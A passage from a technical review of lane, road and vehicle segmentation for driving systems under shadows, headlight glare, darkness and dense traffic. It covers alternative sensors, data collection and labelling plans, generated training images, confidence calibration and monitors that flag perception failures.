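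Rein++ and HGFormer still do poorly on noisy images. With the strongest artificial photon noise on Cityscapes images, Rein++ scored 13.1 per cent and HGFormer 32.9. With a general kind of random noise, they scored 6.2 and 27.2. Segmentation from a cheap camera with its gain turned up on an unlit road could therefore be much worse than the ACDC scores suggest.

Large networks also need more computing power in the car. *RCDINO* (2025) added DINOv2 features to a vehicle detector that uses radar and cameras, which raised mean average precision by 0.7 points but nearly doubled the processing time. The largest network in *DINOv3* (2025) has 7 billion weights, plus 927 million in its segmentation decoder. At one byte per weight, these take up about 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.04 gigabytes for LiDSeg's largest version. A common compromise is to train a small network to copy a large one.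 *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, describes research on adapting pretrained models to unfamiliar conditions as still at an initial stage.

Lane detection has gained far less. Pretrained features raised Lee and colleagues' total F1 on CULane by only 0.2 points, perhaps because CULane's training images already include plenty of night scenes. *DiffusionLane* (2025), which starts from random lines and refines them step by step, scored 74.78 in dazzle light against 74.41 for a rival, a difference well within the margin of error of about 4 points. Pretrained networks also divide the image into fairly large patches, 14 pixels wide for DINOv2, while a lane line 15 centimetres wide covers only 3 pixels at 50 metres with the camera assumed earlier. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) works around this with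 a small trained part that predicts each patch's offset to the bottom end of the marking, then fits curves to the grouped patches. It doesn't report scores by condition.

### What other sensors detect

| Sensor | Lane line | Road edge | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Strong reflection from good paint, weaker from worn or wet paint | Step in height at a kerb or barrier | Shape and distance |
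| Thermal camera | Usually faint | Often clear where warm asphalt meets grass | Warm tyres, engine and exhaust |
| Event camera | Ends of dashes and slanting edges | Edges that move across the image | Moving outlines |
| Radar | Almost nothing | Guardrails and some kerbs | Distance and speed |

Besides distance, lidar measures how much of its laser light each surface reflects, which helps separate paint from asphalt. A thermal camera records heat radiation, so an oncoming headlight appears at most as a warm spot. Thermal cameras are better for finding vehicles than lane lines because paint and asphalt usually have similar temperatures, but a car that has been parked for hours may also be as cool as the road.

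Each pixel of an event camera responds only to changes in brightness, over a very wide dynamic range. As a car drives along a straight solid line, the line stays in the same place in the image, so it triggers few signals. The edge of a shadow across the road does trigger signals, just as paint there would. Radar works in darkness and fog, but its waves are about 4 millimetres long, so a thin layer of paint barely changes their echo.

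*MULTIAQUA* (2025), a paper on segmentation at sea, reviews attempts to combine these sensors on roads. HeatNet, for example, trains on colour and thermal images taken by day and night, guided by networks already trained on each kind of image.

Hyperspectral cameras record many narrow colour bands, but this lowers their resolution. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used a sensor of 2,048 by 1,088 pixels in which each block of 5 by 5 pixels yields one 25-band measurement, so the resulting image was 409 by 216. They cut their network from 31 million weights to 320,000 with no noticeable loss of accuracy, so it took little compute to run.

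### Lidar for lane lines

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) recorded 29 one-minute drives in Germany for *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection*, using a camera and a roof-mounted 128-beam lidar that produced about 34,800 scans. Their baseline method projects the laser points onto a map with 5-centimetre cells, segments the lane lines and fits a curve to each.

| Measure | Average F1 over six test drives | Worst drive |
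|---|---|---|
| Map cells labelled as lane line | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Fitted lines drawn on the map | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Points within 20 cm of the true line | 0.85 | 0.59 |

None of the dataset's 29 drives took place at night or in heavy traffic, and 22 took place in sunshine. The results therefore do not show how lidar performs in the conditions that are hardest for cameras. The paper cites three works for its statement that lidar withstands low light and glare, and one of the three is a placeholder entry.

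Range is the main weakness. The baseline worked up to 40 metres ahead, the edge of its map, but only up to 25 metres in bad weather, a distance a car at motorway speed covers in one second. The Mobileye camera in the Minnesota test tracked lines to at least 83 metres. If the 128 beams were spread evenly over the sensor's 40-degree vertical view from a height of 2 metres, their rings on the road would lie 27 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 4.4 metres apart at 40 metres, where a short lane dash could fall between two rings. Real sensors pack the beams more densely near the horizon, and software can combine successive scans to fill the gaps.

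### Combining camera and depth at night

*IAF-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines camera images with depth to segment roads at night. It converts the depth into surface normals, which give the direction each surface faces and separate a flat road from a kerb in any light. It also estimates the scene's overall brightness and uses it to set the weights of the camera and the normals, which add up to 1. In dark scenes it tends to rely more on the normals.

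The test used 805 night images from nuScenes, a large driving dataset. MaxF is the highest F1 over all confidence cut-offs.

| Network | Input | MaxF | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2, best camera-only network | Camera | 93.46 | 87.63 |
| RoadFormer+ | Camera and normals | 95.96 | 92.23 |
| IAF-Net | Camera and normals | 96.11 | 92.51 |

All three networks that used depth beat all four that did not. IAF-Net's lead over RoadFormer+ was only 0.15 points, so most of the gain came from depth and little from adapting the weights to brightness. Removing the adaptive weights lowered MaxF by 0.70 points in a smaller experiment with 40 per cent of the training images. IAF-Net has 74 million parameters, compared with 27 million for SegFormer-B2.

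The test probably favours depth, because the road labels were generated automatically from lidar points and the depth maps probably came from the same lidar, since nuScenes has no depth camera. An error in the lidar data could then appear in both the input and the labels. Average brightness is also a crude guide to glare, because a black scene with two dazzling headlights can have the same average as an evenly dim one. The test does not score lane lines.

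### Can cameras do the job alone?

Tesla began to deliver cars without radar in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can make driving less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the system has to choose which sensor to rely on. Another argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight, on roads with markings and signs suited to human eyes. Waymo and many other developers combine cameras with lidar and radar, reasoning that these sensors fail in different conditions.

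Combining sensors is difficult when they disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 2 per cent of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of clear scenes, independently. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses 0.04 per cent of obstacles but brakes falsely in 2 per cent of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent but misses rise to 4 per cent. No fixed rule improves both figures, but a system that estimates how reliable each sensor is at that moment can do better, for example by giving the camera less weight in glare. These figures also assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which is not true in heavy rain, for example, because rain degrades both cameras and lidar.

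People drive by sight, so visible light carries enough information for most driving, but a given camera may not capture that information. Different parts of the retina adapt to different brightness levels, and a dazzled driver can look away from the headlights, lower a visor or slow down. A camera behind a dirty windscreen has only one fixed viewpoint.

Recent results partly favour using cameras alone, since pretrained networks have raised night-time scores by far more points than depth has. But those gains came on images that still contained usable detail, whereas another sensor can supply information that glare has wiped out of the image. A US investigation into Tesla crashes in poor visibility concerns cases where the image has lost this information.

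For lane lines, the choice is mostly between cameras and lidar, because radar cannot detect paint. Extra sensors help least in dense traffic. A lidar 2 metres above the road can see over a car 1.5 metres high, but if the far end of the car's roof is 10 metres from the lidar, the car hides the road behind it out to 40 metres, where the Pandar128 map ends.

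## What data should be collected and labelled?

A data collection plan should set targets for how much footage to collect in each condition, such as low sun on a wet road, rather than for total hours of driving, because ordinary driving contains few hard scenes and many nearly identical easy ones.

### Why more ordinary driving adds little

For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for rare situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those. The 11 categories include roadworks, cyclists and debris but no lighting conditions, so the search did not target railing shadows or headlight glare. *M4World* (2026) reports an even rarer case, a lorry hauling trees, which appears in fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of data.

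Night scenes can be scarce even in a dataset built for rare cases. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 scenarios filtered for events such as bad weather, road closures and accidents, and 88 per cent of the scenarios took place by day.

Training on more easy images can make a network worse in hard conditions. In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the lane detector CLRNet on 3,500 images from CULane's normal category, then on 21,000. F1 rose from 83.0 to 87.3 in normal driving but fell from 70.1 to 62.7 on night images. The night images were computer-generated, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real roads.

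People also wasted effort labelling the near-duplicate frames that Honda and Uchida later removed from CULane's training set. Removing them raised F1 from 80.30 to 80.86. The gain is small but probably real, since scores varied by only about 0.05 between training runs.

### A grid of conditions

A collection plan can start from a grid of the conditions that change what the camera records.

| Factor | By day | At night |
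|---|---|---|
| Object casting the shadow | Tree, guardrail, railing with gaps, bridge or building | – |
| Height of the sun | Low, medium, high | – |
| Headlights | – | None, oncoming in the next lane, oncoming beyond a barrier, turning across the car's path |
| Road surface | Dry, wet | Dry, wet |
| Traffic | Light, flowing, dense | Light, flowing, dense |

This gives 72 combinations by day and 24 at night. A team that cannot record all 96 can cover every pair of conditions, such as a railing's shadow with dense traffic, by choosing 12 combinations by day and 12 at night. Errors that occur only when three conditions combine may then go unnoticed. The plan also needs drives on dry, quiet roads in cloudy weather as a baseline.

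Some combinations of conditions take planning to record, such as strong sun on a wet road, which lasts only until the road dries. A planner can use the date, time and place to calculate when a given road will have low sun straight ahead.

### How many images a condition needs

The margin of error used earlier for CULane also gives the number of images needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

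If a detector succeeds in 76 per cent of images, about GFSR's score in dazzle light, measuring that rate to within 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,000 independent images (3.84 × 0.76 × 0.24/0.01²). A margin of 2 points takes about 1,750 images, and a margin of 5 points takes about 280. CULane has about 490 dazzle light frames.

Collecting 7,000 images for each of the 96 combinations in the full grid would take 672,000 images. Collecting 280 for each of the 24 chosen combinations would take only 6,720, and these can still give useful averages. If each type of shadow appears in three combinations, it has 840 images and a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

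Comparing two networks takes fewer images when both are tested on the same ones, because only images on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If that happens in 10 per cent of images, about 3,800 images are enough to measure the difference to within one percentage point.

### Why separate drives count for more than frames

These numbers assume independent images, which neighbouring frames are not. If the results of any two frames from the same stretch of road have a correlation of r, then k stretches with f frames each are worth

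k × f/(1 + (f − 1) × r)

independent images. The table shows what it takes to reach 7,000 with an assumed r of 0.5.

| Frames labelled per stretch | Independent images per stretch | Stretches needed | Frames to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5,250 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3,850 | 38,500 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3,535 | 353,500 |

However many frames a team labels from one stretch of road, they provide no more information than two independent images. Labelling 100 frames per stretch instead of 10 requires 8 per cent fewer stretches but nine times as many labelled frames in total.

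If dazzle light is as common on the road as in CULane's test set, at 1.4 per cent, collecting 3,850 one-minute stretches of it would take about 4,600 hours of ordinary driving. The stretches themselves would last only 64 hours, so a team could collect them much faster by driving only where and when it expected glare.

Training and test images should also come from different roads. If neighbouring frames appear in both sets, a network can score well by memorising the location.

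### Finding rare cases in existing recordings

Car makers and fleet operators already hold far more video than they can label, so they need ways to pick out the useful parts.

A vision-language model can sort clips by content, but its instructions and frame rate may cause it to miss useful shadow scenes. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses one to score 30-second clips for rarity, and an unusual element counts as valuable only if it clearly changed how the car drove. People usually drive straight through a railing's shadow, so this rule would give a low score to a scene that could mislead a lane detector. The model also receives only one frame per second, so a short shadow may not appear in any frame when the car is travelling at 25 metres per second.

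Wang and colleagues used a similar model to tag the 389 hours of driving in *OpenLKA*. They could extend its coarse lighting tags to cover cast shadows and headlights shining into the lens.

Driver takeovers point to moments when a person did not trust the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance. They kept 6,206 after removing planned turns, lane changes, stops and unclear cases. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so clips have to start well before the logged switch-off. Theirs start 10 seconds before. Many of the 6,206 takeovers were responses to a vehicle ahead and give no information about lane lines. The recordings include the system's confidence in each lane line, so a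 search could keep takeovers that follow a sudden drop in confidence. Collecting takeovers still misses every error that the driver didn't notice.

Comparing the outputs of two networks finds errors without a driver. Suppose each network misplaces a lane line in 5 per cent of frames, and in 3 per cent both make the same mistake. They then disagree in 4 per cent of frames, which is a manageable number to review, but the comparison misses the mistakes they share. Networks trained on the same images probably share many mistakes about shadows, so it is better to compare sensors that fail for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of camera and lidar in Sydney located the shaded places under trees where road segmentation was worst. A car can also compare where it placed a line 50 metres ahead with where the line turned out to be when the car got there.

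*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for describing types of failure automatically. The method separates unlabelled images by whether the network is confident on them, then groups similar images within each set. For each uncertain group, it picks sentences from a prepared list that fit that group better than they fit the most similar confident group.

The method was tested on a segmentation network trained on daytime streets, using ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. Night, reflections on the road, shadows on the road and underexposure all lowered accuracy enough to count as failure types. No version of the method found all four. The version that picked the best-fitting sentences found night, but the versions that compared groups missed it because the most similar confident groups also contained night images. Only one version found shadows,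 and only one found reflections. Most versions also named fog and rain, which lowered accuracy too little to count.

The method relies on the network having low confidence when it is wrong. If the network followed a strip of sunlight with high confidence, that image would go into the confident set. The method's sentence list also limits it to failures that someone thought of in advance.

### Driving the same route by day and night

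Repeated drives along one route let researchers compare conditions while the road and buildings stay the same, as in ACDC and Dark Zurich. Annotators can also label a lane line on a clear daytime image, and software can transfer the label to the night image of the same place.

The label transfer has to be very accurate. If the estimated camera direction is wrong by 0.2 degrees, a label 50 metres ahead shifts by 17 centimetres, which is more than the width of a typical line. With the camera assumed earlier, the label lands 3.5 pixels away from a line 3 pixels wide. GPS position alone is enough to find matching images but not to copy thin labels. Software can correct the alignment by matching fixed objects such as poles and kerbs, and people should check a sample of the results. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that LLAMAS, a dataset labelled automatically from maps and lidar, covers more than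 100 metres ahead but contains various wrong labels.

A useful schedule would cover one route under cloud, with low sun ahead, with low sun behind, on a dry night, on a wet night and in rush hour. The drives should take place within a few weeks of each other, before paint wears or roadworks change the layout. Vehicle labels do not transfer between drives because the traffic differs each time. Repeating a route adds little variety, so drives on many different roads are still needed.

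### Labelling rules that change the score

In a frame with four lane lines, lorries might hide 60 per cent of the length of two. If one network stops those two lines at the lorries and another continues them correctly behind, the first network's two lines fail under CULane's scoring, because each covers only 40 per cent of its label and so has an IoU of 0.4.

| Labels | F1 of the network that stops | F1 of the network that continues |
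|---|---|---|
| Hidden parts drawn | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden parts left out | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The labelling rule alone can determine which network scores highest. TTLane, another dataset in Gamerdinger and colleagues' review, labels hidden and visible markings separately, so a network can be scored on each. This is the better choice because a planner needs both scores.

Lines that annotators leave out can also lower a detector's score. CULane labels at most four lines per frame. Zhao and colleagues show the detector ADNet marking a real line at the far left that has no label. If a road has five lines and only four are labelled, a network that correctly marks all five has a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

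Suppose an oncoming car covers 1,000 pixels, and glare makes 200 of them impossible for any annotator to judge. A network labels 750 of the 800 readable pixels, 50 of the unreadable ones and 50 road pixels as car.

| Treatment of the unreadable pixels | IoU for the car |
|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 88% |
| Counted, with labels taken from other video frames | 76% |
| Full credit | 90% |

Annotators should store their best label along with a mask of unreadable pixels, as ACDC does, so that researchers can report scores with and without those pixels. Scores that exclude them measure how well the network labels what is visible, and scores that include them measure how much of a car in the scene the vehicle detects. Separate masks for black and saturated pixels would also help distinguish darkness from glare.

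A single image can combine several conditions, such as darkness and dense traffic. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of four kinds of frame, a detector might succeed in 94 per cent of empty daytime frames, 80 per cent of crowded daytime frames, 88 per cent of empty night frames and 60 per cent of crowded night frames.

| Where crowded night frames go | Night score | Crowded score |
|---|---|---|
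| Night | 74% | 80% |
| Crowded | 88% | 70% |

With the same images and the same detector, the tagging rule determines whether night appears harder than traffic. Tagging each frame for both lighting and traffic separates the results for the four combinations of day or night with light or dense traffic. Those results also show that darkness and traffic together lower the score by 34 points, more than the 20-point sum of their separate losses.

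Real failures also involve combinations of conditions. In their study of production cars, Wang and colleagues found that faded markings were much more likely to cause a lane-keeping failure when they occurred with poor light, bad weather or a complex road layout. Tagging these conditions takes little work compared with drawing lanes, and software can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and GPS position.

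### Can generated images fill the gaps?

Generated night images are attractive because they can reuse daytime labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Lane Detection in Low-light Conditions Using an Efficient Data Enhancement*, trained a network to restyle daytime images as low-light ones. They found that only 14 per cent of the images in CULane's training set showed night, and added 13,000 restyled images with their original lane labels. With these images added, a lane detector's F1 rose from 67.1 to 69.4 at night, from 71.3 to 76.2 in shadow and from 66.0 to 66.4 in dazzle light.

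The night gain remained when the number of generated images varied, with scores between 68.7 and 69.7. The shadow scores in the same experiment were 70.1, 71.5, 76.2, 71.6 and 75.3, with no clear trend, so much of the shadow gain may be chance. The number of images was also chosen by test score, which favours a lucky result. False lines at crossroads increased from 2,199 to 2,346.

Restyling changes the look of an image without calculating where the light goes. In *NPSim*, a thesis published online in February 2025, Zhang (2023) proposes a method that calculates it. The method estimates the shape of the scene from a daytime photograph and builds a three-dimensional model. It then switches on some of the street lamps, windows and headlights that annotators have marked, and traces their light through the scene. This could place reflections and glare correctly, but Zhang built and tested only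 the part that reconstructs the scene's shape, so the thesis provides no evidence yet that the images improve segmentation.

Zhao and colleagues' HG-Lane uses image generators that follow a sketch of the scene's edges, with the labelled lane lines drawn in. It turned 5,000 ordinary CULane images into versions with snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates driving video from a map of the lanes and the positions of vehicles, with seven versions of each real clip, including night and early or late sun with long shadows. The next table shows how much generated images helped lane detection on real night images.

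| Work | Real night test | F1 without generated images | F1 with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CULane | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* | Waymo, lanes in three dimensions | 40.2 | 45.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 200 new images | 22.5 | 60.0 |

The gains are real but hard to compare, because the tests and networks differ. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, simple filters that imitate night, rain and fog reached 41.2, so most of the gain came from the more realistic video. The benefit was largest with 2,000 real training clips and shrank as real clips were added. Its Waymo test has only 144 clips, and only some of them were filmed at night.

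Zhao and colleagues' results also show that tests on generated images can be misleading. The detector that scored 60.0 on real night images scored 91.6 on generated ones, the same as on ordinary daytime images, so the generated nights were evidently too easy. HG-Lane draws the labelled lines into each image, so the paint probably stays visible where real darkness or glare would hide it. On the real images of all five conditions, F1 at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 was only 27.5, so many detected lines were only roughly in the right place.

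Generated images can also teach a network about a new camera position. In *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect lines with a camera on the side of a car. They warped 2,200 CULane images to that viewpoint, filled in the road hidden by the original car's bonnet and pasted in the side of their own car. SCNN's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.69. They report better robustness to shadows but give no separate score for them, and the training and test images all show daytime. The 1,081 test images came from one seven-minute video. If each ten seconds counts as a stretch, and frames are as similar as assumed earlier, the test images are equivalent to at most 84 independent images, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

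Generated images are therefore most useful for training in conditions where real images are scarce, and a team should mix them with real ones. In the LanEvil++ experiments, 100 real images recovered more than half of the performance a detector lost by training only in a simulator. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that unfiltered synthetic data can add visual errors and make a network's confidence less reliable, and that there is no standard way to measure how many rare cases such data cover. Testing still requires real images of each condition in the grid, so the labelling budget should go to them first.

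## Can the system tell when its segmentation is wrong?

A driving system can often recognise that its camera is blinded, but it has much more trouble recognising a false lane line that looks real, which is more dangerous. If the network detects no left lane line, the software can recognise that something is missing, because most roads have one. It can then follow the right line at the usual lane width, hold its last path or alert the driver. If the network labels the edge of a shadow as the left line with 95 per cent confidence, the controller steers by it without warning the driver.

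For vehicles and pedestrians, the errors that go unnoticed are missed detections. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that another sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but nothing flags a missed one.

### What a stated confidence should mean

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90 per cent of the lines it reports with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. The table shows a hypothetical overconfident network.

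| Stated confidence | Lines reported | Correct lines | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 80% | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% |

The gaps between stated and actual accuracy are 5, 10 and 10 points. Their average, weighted by the number of lines, is 7 points and is called the expected calibration error. If the software steers only by lines with a confidence of at least 80 per cent, it uses 850 lines. At the stated accuracy, 80 of them would be wrong, but 135 are.

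The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score z by a constant T before converting it to a confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). With T = 1.34, the three confidences become 90, 74 and 58 per cent, and the calibration error falls to about 2 points. But the ranking of candidate lines doesn't change, so the detector still chooses the same ones. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting more flexible corrections to a small set of labelled images can change the pixel labels and make the segmentation worse. It also notes that confidence is often unreliable near the edges of objects, and a distant lane line is so thin that nearly all of it is edge.

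A lane line also has to be in the right place. For object detectors, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a stricter calibration error that penalises confident but badly placed boxes. A detector scores perfectly only if its confidence in each box equals the box's IoU, a measure of its overlap with the true box.

### Confidence and the position of the line

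Leading lane detectors fall well short of this standard. Those that start from candidate lines learn their confidence from a yes-or-no label for whether the candidate belongs to a lane, which carries little information about how accurately the candidate is placed. When Wang and colleagues developed GFSR, they found a correlation of only 0.40 between this confidence and the candidate's IoU with the true lane, so confidence would account for 16 per cent of the variation in IoU in a straight-line fit.

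GFSR adds a small network that estimates the IoU of each candidate, written here as q. In training, the target for q is the measured IoU if the candidate matches a true lane, and 0 if it does not. On CULane, the detector then replaces the original confidence p with

score = p × (0.4 + 0.6 × q).

A candidate with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 scores 0.63, and one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 scores 0.75, so the detector now ranks the better-placed line higher. The correlation rose to 0.69, which corresponds to 48 per cent of the variation. F1 rose only from 81.08 to 81.29 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 64.12 to 65.00 at 0.75. Cai and colleagues had the same aim but used no extra network. They trained their detector's existing confidence score on how well each line is placed.

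The estimate q comes from the same image features as p, so a strip of sunlight with clean edges can cause errors in both. Wang and colleagues report only an overall correlation, not one for each condition. GFSR scored slightly lower on shadows than CLRerNet, the detector it builds on.

An overall calibration figure can hide severe overconfidence in a rare condition. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 lines, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 9,000 are correct, which is perfect calibration overall. If 140 of those lines come from dazzle light frames, matching their share of CULane, and only 84 of the 140 are correct, accuracy in glare is 60 per cent. The other 9,860 lines are 90.4 per cent accurate, which offsets the glare errors in the overall figure.

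Corrections fitted to ordinary driving can also fail when the light changes. For *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained the lane detector CLRNet on daytime clips from OpenLane, then estimated its F1 on other clips without using their labels. Averaging the detector's raw confidences gave errors of 0.098 at night and 0.145 at dawn and dusk. Adding an offset measured on daytime clips increased the errors to 0.150 and 0.162. The paper's own method, which also uses features of the whole image, had errors of 0.113 and 0.118. It needs a clip of about 200 frames, or 10 seconds at 20 frames per second, so it suits searching fleet recordings better than warning a driver.

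### Which check catches which condition

The entries in this table follow from how each check works, not from a single test of all of them.

| Check | Cast shadow | Headlight glare | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | Misses false lines that the networks share | Catches faint lines | Catches doubtful guesses about hidden lines |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | Mostly misses | Catches it if training contained little glare | Misses, because traffic is common in training |
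| Test for saturated areas | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Consistency over time | Catches short false lines, misses long ones | Catches flickering lines and moving reflections | Catches false lines that move with a lorry |
| Map | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Paths of other vehicles | Catches if there is traffic | Often no traffic ahead to follow | Catches |
| Lidar | Catches | Catches | Misses what lorries hide |

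### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout does something similar with one network, running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little training data, which these methods estimate, from uncertainty caused by noise in the image. More training images could therefore reduce uncertainty about railing shadows, but not about a saturated patch. Both methods are hard to use in real time because five networks, or five runs of one network, need about five times the computation.

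A system's estimate of its own uncertainty can rise where errors are likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives examples in which the estimated uncertainty of road and lane positions was higher at night and at a junction hidden by trees. A few examples can't show how often errors are missed. *Centaur* (2025) reports detection rates, but for networks that plan a car's path. With a low alarm threshold, one uncertainty measure caught 47 per cent of failures but classified only 35 per cent of all cases correctly. Raising the threshold increased the share classified correctly to 71 per cent, but the measure then caught only 7 per cent of failures.

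Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran the most relevant test for lanes in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They monitored LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from seven cameras, and counted a frame as a failure if its matched lanes were misplaced by more than half a metre on average. They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good frame, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

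| Information the monitor used | AUROC | Frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| How unfamiliar the network's internal features were | 0.64 to 0.73 | 16 to 50% |
| Internal features, with training on past failures | 0.78 | 32% |
| Only the reported lanes, with training on past failures | 0.83 | 33% |

The shape, spacing and confidence of the reported lanes predicted failure better than unfamiliarity did, and adding the internal features did not clearly help. Yet when the researchers discarded the riskiest 40 per cent of frames, 23 per cent of the rest still had errors above half a metre. The test also excluded missed and extra lanes, so a false line along a shadow would not count as an error.

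A good overall AUROC may only mean that the monitor recognises difficult situations. In a second experiment, on a path-planning network, the driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.80, because errors were common in turns. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. A lane monitor could similarly learn that night frames are risky without learning which of them are segmented wrongly.

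### Saturated and blinded areas

Software can detect glare directly by counting saturated pixels, but their position matters as much as their number, because a white patch in the sky is harmless and one on the lane line beside oncoming traffic is not. NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, which Bajpayee describes on the company's developer blog, therefore marks areas that contain no information, because dirt covers the lens or the sun has saturated the pixels, separately from areas where glare, rain or fog reduces visibility. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) notes that shutter speed and exposure change how glare looks, so a monitor that works on one camera may not work on another.

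Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity s of 12 kinds of image damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The camera's health score is the product of (1 − s)^w over all 12, where w is larger for more dangerous damage. With no other damage, glare of severity 0.3 (w = 1.65) gives a score of 0.7^1.65, or 0.56, which counts as critical. Low light of the same severity (w = 1.3) gives 0.63, which counts only as degraded.

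As the researcher gradually darkened the images, this health score triggered a warning before an object detector had lost a fifth of its accuracy. The detector's own confidence gave no early warning. Under artificial glare, the health score also triggered a warning, but the detector never lost that much accuracy, so the test can't show whether the warning was useful. The test did not measure lane detection.

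Kees and colleagues compare 12 simple properties of an image, including overexposure, underexposure and contrast, with those of the training images. When the image is unusual, their system lowers the confidence required to report a pedestrian. The same rule would be wrong for lane lines, because it would let more false lines through.

Direct tests work only for the faults they target. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes an alarm for surveillance cameras that detects blocked lenses and sudden changes of light. The alarm caught 67 per cent of the faults it was designed for and 2 per cent of others. It raised no false alarms in 9 hours, but the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours (the 95 per cent upper limit).

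### Consistency over time

Paint stays fixed to the road, so a detected line that jumps or flickers is suspect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that check for flickering detections, though mainly in object detection. The same approach should expose ghost images, which move with the headlight, and tyres mistaken for a line, which move with the lorry. It misses a guardrail's shadow, which is also fixed to the road and can run beside the lane for hundreds of metres.

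Lane width is another quick check. A false line 60 centimetres inside a 3.5-metre lane makes the lane appear 2.9 metres wide. A check with a tolerance of 40 centimetres would catch this error but miss one of 30 centimetres.

Networks that use several frames reduce flicker, but this may also remove a sign that the segmentation is wrong. On the video dataset VIL-100, the network by Zhang and colleagues flickered on 2.3 per cent of lanes and missed 3.0 per cent in two successive frames, so more than half of these failures would not have appeared as flicker. For object detection with lidar, *TRIM* (2026) presents what the researchers believe is the first monitor to take earlier scans into account.

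### Maps, other vehicles and other sensors

A detailed map is unaffected by shadow, glare or traffic, but the car has to know its own position precisely to use it. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) warns that poor positioning causes detected lines to be matched to the wrong lines on the map. In a 3.5-metre lane, an error of more than 1.75 metres, half the lane width, is enough to cause this. To notice a line that is 60 centimetres out of place, the car needs a position accurate to perhaps 20 centimetres. The map may also be wrong after roadworks.

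The paths of vehicles ahead are most useful in dense traffic, when the lines are hardest to see. Cars can also share lane detections by radio. *CoLD Fusion* (2025) describes a way to combine them, so a car could receive the position of lines that a lorry hides from it. Cars in a convoy may still make the same mistake if they all drive through the shadow that a railing casts in low sun.

Lidar is the most independent check for errors caused by shadows and glare, because it does not detect a line where there is only a shadow. The section on sensors covers its strengths and limits.

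### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that judges most frames correctly can still produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 1 per cent of frames contain a dangerous lane error, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them while flagging 5 per cent of good frames. Of 10,000 frames, it flags 80 bad ones and 495 good ones, so only about one warning in seven is real. At 20 frames per second, that is about one false warning every second. Requiring a warning to last half a second would remove many of them, but the monitor would then also miss errors that last a single frame.

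Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the trade-off between missed objects and false detections for an object detector. A confidence cut-off chosen to miss 20 per cent of objects on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate cut-offs for night images returned the miss rate to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The car also has to recognise which condition it is in before it can choose the cut-off.

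One proposal is for the designer to choose how many false alarms, λ, are acceptable to avoid one missed object. The system should then keep every detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 9, the cut-off is 10 per cent. The rule depends on calibration, meaning that about 10 per cent of the detections given a probability of 10 per cent must be real, at night as well as by day.

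### What the vehicle can do with a warning

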